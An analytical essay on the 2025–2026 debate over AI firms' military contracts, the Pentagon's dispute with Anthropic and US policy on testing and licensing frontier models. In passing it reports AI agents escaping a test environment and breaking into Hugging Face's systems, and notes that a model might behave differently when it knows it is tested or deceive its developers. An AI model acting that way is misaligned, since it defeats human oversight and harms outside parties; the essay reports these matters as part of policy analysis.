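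Safety researchers also reply that failure rates from testing are useful to a buyer only if the system behaves the same way in use. An advanced model, unlike a shutdown valve, might recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, so the old methods may be necessary but not enough. Khlaaf and West accept that some researchers have begun to write AI safety cases that engineers could check. Their remaining objection is that this work lacks thresholds and leaves "AI advisors" to decide what is tolerable.

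The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) drew on more than 400 pages that the outlet had obtained by suing the government. It reported that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed, under their July 2025 contracts, to provide "risk forecasting" about their own technology. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes". Her first point is the better one. Nobody independent has to check the forecasts, and the Pentagon may treat them as settling how much risk is acceptable. Forecasting risk is still a technologist's job by Starr's own division of labour, and it is useful for a supplier to warn its customer about likely failures.

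### Refusal or assurance

Critics disagree about whether any version of this work would be acceptable. Khlaaf and West want military AI to meet the same standards as other weapons systems and comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). They describe the purpose of military testing as preventing casualties while "maximizing the destruction of intended adversaries", and few of the Maven protesters would have described it that way. In *The Business of Military AI*, Ayoub (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, also objects to military AI "without oversight and safeguards", which leaves room for military AI that has them.

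Other critics want AI kept out of targeting. In June 2026, Amnesty International and more than 200 other organisations and individuals backed a joint statement on AI in warfare. Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop* sums up the statement by calling tech companies "the new arms dealers". The full text, which the Association for Progressive Communications published as *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, asks companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The demand covers language models that support decisions as well as systems that generate targets. The signatories argue that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the harm.

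The signatories' demands still allow some military contracts. For AI outside the kill chain, they ask companies to make sure that it doesn't contribute to violations of international law, and to turn down a contract if they can't. An army could presumably still buy payroll software.

For now the two positions lead to nearly the same conclusion, because no AI company has shown that its model meets an engineering threshold for targeting. If one did, Khlaaf and West would lose their main objection to that use. The signatories might still refuse, because they also object to the speed and scale of killing that AI makes possible, and a more accurate system could increase both.

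### Contracts and power

The third argument would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. In March 2026, a few days after the Trump administration cut off Anthropic for refusing the military unrestricted use of its models, many people in the technology industry were praising the company. In *Let's Be Evil*, Hanna, Muldowney and Bender (2026) told their readers not to join in. They write a newsletter linked to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and two of them, Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, also wrote *The AI Con*, a book attacking AI hype.

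Hanna and colleagues base their case on an argument the writer Naomi Klein made on their podcast. Klein argued that AI companies have an unworkable business model and have run short of products that consumers will pay for. Governments are more dependable customers, so the companies hope for a "bailout" through public contracts. In return, the state gets technology for war and surveillance. Klein described the Trump administration as "a merger between Big Tech and Washington". Hanna and colleagues add that the deal spreads an ideology in which speed is always good, targets are just data and errors are expected. They conclude that "Anthropic is no hero here", though they accept that any company's resistance to Trump is "noteworthy".

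Part of the newsletter attacks the company's associates, repeating Gebru's description of effective altruists as a dangerous cult with roots in eugenics. This description gives readers little information about the contract. The economic argument deserves more attention, and readers can check it against some figures.

The Pentagon's four contracts of 2025 were worth up to $800 million in total. According to the AI Index, an annual survey of the industry, investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023. Even if the Pentagon had paid the maximum on all four contracts, the money would have come to about 3 per cent of that year's investment, which is very little for a rescue. In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* cites a study by the anthropologist Roberto González, who found that the five biggest military and intelligence contracts with major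 technology companies between 2019 and 2022 totalled more than $62 billion. But those contracts came before the boom in language models and went to large established companies, so they show how much the wider industry earns from the military, not that military money is keeping AI developers in business.

Klein was talking about what companies hope for, and a first contract can lead to bigger ones. Her allies have since widened the claim. In October 2026, Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, spoke of a "slow bailout" of AI companies at the public's expense. Because that version doesn't depend on the Pentagon, it is a weaker argument against military contracts in particular.

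The documents The Intercept obtained support the idea of a merger better than that of a bailout. All four companies agreed to help shape the Pentagon's strategy on advanced AI and to comment on its plans for adopting it. In exchange, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats to guide what they developed next. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, allows the company's engineers to work inside combatant commands. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, said that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon. A supplier in this position helps the customer decide what to buy, which gives it influence far out of proportion to the contract's price. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, a June 2026 report written with the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes the result as "a new military-industrial complex" in which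 the same tools serve both war and surveillance at home.

The Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic is evidence against calling the relationship a merger. Partners in a merger don't normally try to drive each other out of business, and the quarrel suggests that the two sides still have separate interests. Critics can answer that the Pentagon quickly reached agreements with Anthropic's three rivals, so the industry as a whole stayed close to the state even though one company didn't. Both points are fair. "Merger" is too strong a word for a relationship in which the government can punish its supplier, but the government's power to punish a supplier for setting limits also worries the critics.

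### Limits that protect Americans

The limits Anthropic defended give critics a further reason not to treat it as a hero. The company refused to drop two limits from its contract, one on mass domestic surveillance and one on fully autonomous weapons. But it said in its public statement that it had "never raised objections to particular military operations" and that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon.

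"Domestic" means inside the United States, so Anthropic's first red line doesn't apply if an American unit intercepts 40,000 messages a night from a contested district overseas. The second doesn't apply either, as long as an officer approves each name on the list. A family in that district would notice no difference if the contract had neither red line.

The objection has spread beyond academic critics. The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand* complains that the company has few red lines about using its products "to kill non-Americans". The magazine also quotes Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist turned journalist, who suspects that Anthropic's quarrel with the government was good marketing, since the company's whole appeal rests on seeming more ethical than OpenAI. Poulson offers no direct evidence that Anthropic planned it that way, and a company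 that wanted only good publicity could have gotten it without losing the government as a customer. But the complaint about non-Americans doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

Anthropic's defenders can say that the rule on autonomous weapons protects people of every nationality. They can also argue that domestic surveillance is a special case, because a government that watches its own citizens can find its opponents before they organise and may never have to leave office, whereas spying on foreigners doesn't remove the voters' power to replace it. Anthropic made a related point when it said that AI can in some cases "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

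This explains why the company might put domestic surveillance first. It doesn't explain why surveillance abroad should need no limit, and people abroad can't vote the American government out. The critics' objection stands, although some of their own work has a similar bias. In 2024, for example, Khlaaf and colleagues recommended restricting the flow of citizens' personal data so that adversaries couldn't target them, which wouldn't protect the people whom the citizens' own army is watching. Critics who want to persuade officials in Washington often write about American security.

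### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Elon Musk, called for slower AI development because of the danger to humanity. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, replied that existential risk is "a highly convenient way" of not dealing with harms that everybody can already see. She found the timing suspicious, because Americans of all parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She argued that a public that has to choose between apocalypse and salvation will overlook what AI is already doing, including in war.

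A popular reply is that the warnings are sincere. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Alexander also points out that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence against a plot, but Lennard had set motives aside and was arguing about effects, and even sincere warnings can take up space in the news.

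The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the effect on ordinary people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

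Each participant saw one of three sets of five headlines with short introductions, or no headlines. The sets covered AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms and its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the sets would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

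The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But participants in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. In the first experiment, headlines about extinction even made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm.

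One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual standard of significance after a correction for the large number of tests (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small change in the opposite direction that could easily have been chance. A rough calculation from its reported figures suggests that reading about extinction is unlikely to lower the rating by more than about 0.2 points.

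This counts against the simplest version of Lennard's argument, in which one fear crowds out another in the reader's mind, but it is weaker evidence against other versions. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, while a newspaper reader may see such stories for years. Hoes and Gilardi's main results don't separate military harms from other harms, and people who worry about bias or lost jobs may give no thought to target lists in another country. Most importantly, the participants were members of the public, not editors choosing stories, officials drafting rules or foundations awarding grants. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that debate about long-term risk doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, also notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise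 and regulators' attention.

The distraction argument has been tested only loosely for legislation. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the argument into premises and looked for evidence of each. Google search trends suggested that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. For legislation they had only examples, none of which concerned the military: California's governor had signed several bills against deepfakes but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk, and Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They judged the argument "largely unsupported", though they allowed that immediate and existential risks might sometimes compete. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

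Khlaaf cited the same executive order as evidence that policymakers had become fixated on CBRN weapons. Both readings can be correct, because rules against bias and fraud at home don't restrict targeting abroad. The critics can therefore point to a documented gap in military policy, but they lack evidence that talk of extinction caused it. Governments have their own reasons for exempting their armies from rules, and they might have left ISTAR unregulated even if nobody had ever mentioned bioweapons.

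Critics and safety researchers also disagree about what kind of risk some events represent. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's software agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Khlaaf, speaking for the AI Now Institute, called the story of machines going rogue a distraction and blamed "a task with poor parameters". Yet in September she cited such break-ins as a reason to doubt that these companies should advise the Pentagon on risk. A safety researcher would see the break-ins as an early loss of control, while Khlaaf saw negligence by the companies. Either diagnosis is a reason to keep such a system away from a list of targets until somebody independent has tested it.

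The distraction claim is hardest to judge when it is about funding. Coefficient Giving's estimated grants for AI safety in 2025 were two hundred times AI Now's grant for research on national security. That imbalance doesn't show that AI safety took money from work on present harms, because a donor trying to prevent catastrophes might otherwise have funded work on pandemics or nuclear weapons. Showing diversion would require evidence that funders moved grants from present harms to future ones, and neither the critics nor their opponents have produced it.

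## Why have some safety researchers wanted the state involved?

Critics tend to see closeness between AI companies and the government as a danger in itself. Many safety researchers have spent years asking for more of it, because they don't trust private firms to handle very powerful AI alone. They rarely asked for defence contracts, but the debate often treats three different things a state can do as if they were the same.

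As a regulator, the state makes rules for developers and can stop them from releasing a model. As a tester, it examines models for dangerous abilities, whether or not it can act on what it finds. As a customer, it buys models and uses them, including in war. A government can do any one of these without the others, and combining them creates conflicts. A tester's job is to find serious faults, but a government that already depends on the model has a reason to hope there are none.

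### Too dangerous for a private company

In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of US government project would take over the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He was mainly making a forecast in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, but he also argued that such a project was the only sane option.

Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would be a weapon. A lead of a few months might decide a war, and a chief executive who commanded such a system might be able to overthrow the US government. The executive wouldn't need loyal employees, because AI would be doing most of their work. States have long-established ways of restraining people who control overwhelming force, including courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders. AI companies' own restraints, he wrote, had "collapsed the first time they were tested".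 He was apparently thinking of OpenAI's board, which fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

He also worried about competition. He expected a chaotic year or so in which AI systems did the research to build their successors. A company that paused for three months to check an ambiguous safety result would fall behind its rivals, so none would pause. A government in charge of all the companies could decide to give up some of the country's lead to make the systems safer. He thought ordinary regulation would be too slow, but he also wasn't confident that the government would be competent.

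This argument supports making the state a customer of AI companies, and also giving it a much larger role. Aschenbrenner expected AI companies to end up working with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin do, perhaps in a joint venture with the government. He wrote that the state would be necessary "regardless of the Administration".

The step about generals is weak, because if AI lets a chief executive do without employees who might object, it also lets a president do without such officers. Researchers studying power concentration have since taken up this problem. Aschenbrenner did suggest that the Senate should confirm the project's top officials, because the Manhattan Project had been kept secret from Congress. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) goes further, proposing seven safety features for a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of the most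 advanced AI development.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, share much of Aschenbrenner's fear but reject his solution. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. The three argue that satellites would easily spot a giant government project in the desert, and that China would sabotage it rather than wait to find out whether the Americans would control the world or lose control of their AI. China's options would range from spying and secretly spoiling a training run to missile strikes on data centres. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already exists.

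Some safety researchers want the state involved mainly to test AI models. Much of what is known about weapons of mass destruction is secret, so a company can't fully check whether its model would help someone build one, but officials can. Hendrycks and colleagues would make these tests mandatory. They are wary of licensing because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest instead that the law presume a developer partly responsible if someone uses its model to cause great harm.

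This argument is stronger than Aschenbrenner's because it requires much less of the government. It also gives a company no reason to sell the government anything.

### Guarding models against theft

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model and strip out its safeguards. Aschenbrenner thought the risk of theft was almost enough by itself to justify a government project. He argued that no private company could stop Chinese intelligence services from stealing its model if they made that their top priority. The state would have to vet and monitor researchers, move them into secure rooms and guard the data centres. Otherwise a company's caution would achieve little, because a less careful foreign government would soon have the same model.

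Hendrycks and his co-authors consider security at that level implausible. They write that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and that many of their colleagues would also have trouble getting cleared for secret work. Forcing these people out would send their skills abroad. The three would settle for keeping models away from terrorists and from insiders who want to publish them, because a model anyone can download may be more dangerous than one stolen by a rival superpower. The government's main role would then be to share intelligence about hackers and help companies screen applicants.

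On either view, the state acts as a guard, which is not quite the same as regulating, testing or buying. Police can protect a bank without being its customers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, takes a similar approach. It orders agencies to work with "willing private-sector companies" on threat intelligence, staff vetting and joint security exercises, without requiring those companies to hold a military contract. But it compares some of this help to what defence suppliers already get, so companies with contracts may find that help easier to obtain.

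### Learning by using

Another argument does depend on sales. Officials who work with a model every day should learn before others how capable it is and how it fails, and they may then take warnings about the next model more seriously. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington involved early, partly so that key officials would have a couple of years to learn about the technology. Evan Hubinger defended Anthropic's Palantir deal by arguing that people worried about catastrophe have to engage with the US government. His argument rests on a similar hope, as does the common claim that a supplier gets "a seat at the table".

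Some evidence suggests that officials do learn this way. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to speed up its use of generative AI. According to the Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, the group acknowledged "a technology that will never be perfect". It warned that models make things up, can't explain their outputs and are open to attack, and that methods for evaluating them are limited. It urged commanders to use generative AI only for work it was well suited to.

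But these are a buyer's complaints about reliability, and an official couldn't learn from them whether a much more capable model might deceive the people overseeing it. Using AI also makes an army dependent on it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that an officer who is supposed to review an AI's suggestions will end up clicking "accept, accept, accept". They also expect that an army built around AI won't be able to remove it without endangering the country. An official in that army may know the system very well and still be the least likely person to recommend switching it off.

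A government tester would learn most of the same things without coming to depend on the product. Officials can also learn in a classroom, and the June memorandum orders a training course for national security staff on what advanced AI can and can't do.

### Keeping democracies ahead

The argument that leads most directly to military contracts, associated with Dario Amodei, is that democracies must not let autocracies overtake them in AI. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* quotes his rule that Anthropic will support national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

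A country's military strength depends on its army putting new inventions to use, as well as on its laboratories producing them. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War and Germany adopted far more systematically by the Second. They recommend that states secure their own supply of drones and carefully bring AI into military command and hacking. If they are right, a company that wants democracies to win has a reason to sell to their militaries that the arguments about testing and theft don't provide.

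Amodei's exception also gives his company a principled basis for refusing some work. Mass surveillance of a country's own people is typical of autocracies, so a company that sells to the Pentagon to defend democracy can consistently refuse to help with it. The exception applies less clearly to fully autonomous weapons, since a democracy could use them against a foreign army without becoming less democratic.

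Hendrycks and his co-authors are less worried about these weapons than Anthropic is. They think human approval of every minor engagement may matter less than human approval of attacks that could escalate a war. They worry about a "flash war", in which a small AI error sets off retaliation before anyone can intervene, much as automated trading contributed to the 2010 stock market flash crash. Their position differs greatly from the 2018 pledge, whose signers said nobody should leave the decision to take a life to a machine.

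The argument from competition has no obvious stopping point, because any Chinese advance becomes a reason for another contract. Khlaaf and West's complaint that fear of China makes unreliable systems look acceptable is strongest against this argument. The same fear also weakens the case for the state as a regulator, because a government that is afraid of falling behind will hesitate to stop its own best model. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger. They recall that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and write that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of losing control of more than 10 per cent.

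### Safety researchers who reject the race

Some safety researchers therefore want governments to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. It favours international cooperation and deterrence, in which a mutual threat of sabotage slows both sides down. The paper treats the stability of such a standoff as less certain than Hendrycks and his co-authors do. Threats could escalate into war, and if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, missile strikes would be the only deterrent left.

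People who oppose building superintelligence need the state most, because only governments can impose a ban. But they need the state as a regulator, and being a customer may make it less willing to regulate. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to fail because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities", such as hacking. If they are right, supporters of a ban have their own reason to oppose defence contracts, since every contract gives the government a greater stake in the technology they want it to prohibit. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban did not mention these contracts.

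### Did supporters of government control change their minds?

In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its two red lines, the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", a label that restricts the use of a supplier's products in defence work. Many safety researchers sided with Anthropic. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused them of hypocrisy, writing that "every single person" who had favoured government control of AI was now against it.

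The fullest reply came from Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, counted himself among those who had called for more oversight. He argued that Andreessen had reduced a complicated question to whether there should be more or less government. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety, and still object if the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes from anyone who wants to pass.

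This answers the charge of contradiction. Wiblin and others had asked the government to regulate and test AI. In the contract dispute, the government was a customer that wanted its supplier to remove safeguards, and having supported safety standards doesn't oblige anyone to welcome that.

The charge hardly applies to someone who wanted mandatory tests. It is stronger against someone who argued, as Aschenbrenner did, that the state should command advanced AI whoever is president, because that person can't easily complain that the wrong president has taken command. Wiblin partly concedes this with another example, of a person who thinks cities should make their own planning decisions but lives under a mayor who blocks all new housing. He says this person may judge both the process and its result. That is reasonable, but it means that anyone who asks for more state power also has to say what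 should limit that power when a bad government holds it.

A commenter on Wiblin's text on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with much of it but saw a different danger, that many in the community had become increasingly uncritical of Anthropic simply because it was standing up to an opponent they disliked. The commenter knew nobody in the community who had taken the government's side.

### The nuclear comparison

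The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, had made a more difficult objection in March 2026. Anthropic and other leading companies had spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and asking for similar controls on its spread. If the comparison is right, an elected government has a much stronger claim to control AI than a company does. The companies had assumed that they would be AI's responsible guardians, and did not expect a government to agree about the danger and then decide that somebody else should be in charge. The institute also suspected them of a commercial motive, since strict controls would keep out competitors.

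The argument is sound in principle, and Aschenbrenner had already accepted its conclusion. He pointed out that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. The argument is much less convincing as an explanation of what the Pentagon was doing in March. A government that feared private nuclear weapons would want tighter limits on their use, but the Pentagon was asking for looser limits on the use of AI. Wiblin made a related point in answer to Ben Thompson, a technology writer who thought any state would try to crush a company that was building such power. If this were the motive, Wiblin argued, the government would have gone after the whole industry, worried about designs leaking to China and asked Congress for new laws, rather than singling out one company over a contract.

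The objection looked stronger three months later, when the government did treat an AI model like a dangerous material by using export controls, a standard tool for stopping the spread of weapons.

### June 2026

Within two weeks that month, the US government acted as tester, customer and regulator of the same technology.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order sets up a secret benchmark for how well AI models can hack. Any model above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model", and its developer can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence.

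A safety researcher could welcome this as a start, but the benchmark covers only hacking. It would not cover a model that deceived its developers but was poor at breaking into computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, including alignment with human values, to protecting AI systems from attack. It adds that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if large developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the problems.

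The order also gives the decision about the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon. So the department that buys AI models also has the main say in which ones the government examines. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that testers need access to secrets, but a tester could have that access without being part of the biggest military customer. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, is one example.

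The June memorandum, issued three days later, set out what the government wanted as a customer. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must ensure that no company can block the use of a system on which American forces depend. Suppliers may not make major changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies should end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many people read the rule on ending contracts as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

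Much of this is what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment, meaning that a model does what its operator wants. Safety researchers have worked on that for years, and the memorandum orders more research on it. But the memorandum also prevents the supplier from shutting the model off. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw in a model after delivery, it would need the government's approval before making a major change to fix it.

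On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and that the company shut off the models for everyone. According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic thought the order might come from a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

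The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out. It lifted the controls after eighteen days. Anthropic's brief announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reposted on 30 June, gave no reason for the change.

OpenAI was more cautious. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and Altman called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme had become voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by an author at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation,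 similarly describes the executive order as licensing in disguise from the day Trump signed it.

Two cases are limited evidence of a system, but "licensing" is a fair word when a company holds back a product until officials approve it. It is an odd kind of licensing, because a licence normally comes with published criteria and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "the worst version" of a licensing regime, arbitrary and imposed after the event.

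The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. In an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether companies could share those models with other governments. His earlier analysis for the Center for American Progress gave examples of how officials could abuse such a scheme. They could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delay one company's release while approving a release from a competitor the president had invested in.

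These events support one part of the safety researchers' case, which is that the state can stop the release of a model within hours. No voluntary promise by a company guarantees that. But nobody outside could check whether the June order prevented a dangerous release or punished Anthropic, which the Pentagon was fighting in court. The government's dispute with Anthropic as a customer made the order harder to trust, though Conner concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that a different administration might have done the same.

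Conner wants Congress to give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic asked for something close to this in June. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably still object that officials lack the expertise to decide which models are safe enough to release.

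## What happened when the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" in 2026?

### The memo of 9 January

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began privately in the autumn of 2025, when they were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give AI models to all three million of the Pentagon's soldiers and civilian staff. Officials told the company it would have to drop every limit on how the military used the model. Anthropic's terms for the military were already loose, and by January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking. The company agreed to give up most of the remaining limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Neither side disputes this account, which Judge Rita Lin set out in August in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District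 Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into general policy. His six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to write "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The instruction appears under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

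Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment. The sentence comes in a paragraph about how quickly the Pentagon learns and adopts new tools, so he may have meant agreement between its offices rather than the behaviour of AI models.

On either reading, Hegseth wanted fewer checks. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and he set up a board that could waive any requirement Congress hadn't written into law. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find out whether a model behaves differently in the field than it did in tests. One of his seven priority projects would build AI agents for managing battles, including "kill chain execution". He had now made official the preference for quick trials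 over slow certification that Khlaaf and West had complained about in 2025.

### From ultimatum to designation

From December to early March, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He presented both points as facts about his product and said he wasn't second-guessing how the military fights. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

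The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, Pentagon contractors and every other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and take Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon needs it.

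Amodei refused on 26 February. He began *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) by declaring his belief in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and recalled that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Little in the statement would have pleased the people who protested against Project Maven. O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press reported that the company was not walking away from the talks.

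At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

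OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a staff memo that the news site The Information later published.

The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March and were much narrower than Hegseth's post. The next day, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the label covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and so did not affect most customers. He also announced that Anthropic would sue. The Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

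Two days before those letters arrived, Michael signed a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning they arrived, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What the Pentagon said it wanted

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic had refused to allow. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he pointed out is illegal, and that it did not want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

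The Pentagon said it objected to a supplier setting terms. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

The best evidence for this charge is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering the calls as a way around its limits, though no commander would want to depend on a company answering its phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other part in military decisions. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The record doesn't show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon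 before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

If the Pentagon wanted neither use, a contract that ruled them out would have restricted it little in practice. Its objection could still be sincere, since a customer may refuse on principle to let a supplier limit what it does within the law. But Parnell's denial didn't address Amodei's argument that the law had not kept up with the surveillance AI makes possible. A promise to obey the law doesn't prevent surveillance that is legal only because Congress never foresaw it.

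### The open letters

Staff at Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", before Anthropic's deadline passed. In a passage that the blogger Manton Reece (2026) reposted, they wrote of the Pentagon, "They’re trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in." They hoped this tactic would fail if staff at each company knew where the others stood.

The Google and OpenAI employees' demand matched Anthropic's two red lines. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that they asked both companies' leaders to keep refusing to let their models be used for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight". Their demand therefore had the same gaps that critics found in Anthropic's limits, and they didn't ask the companies to stop selling AI to the military.

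The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, published after the designation, put the total at nearly 1,000. By then OpenAI had made its agreement. Whether OpenAI had abandoned the signers' position depends on the wording of its contract.

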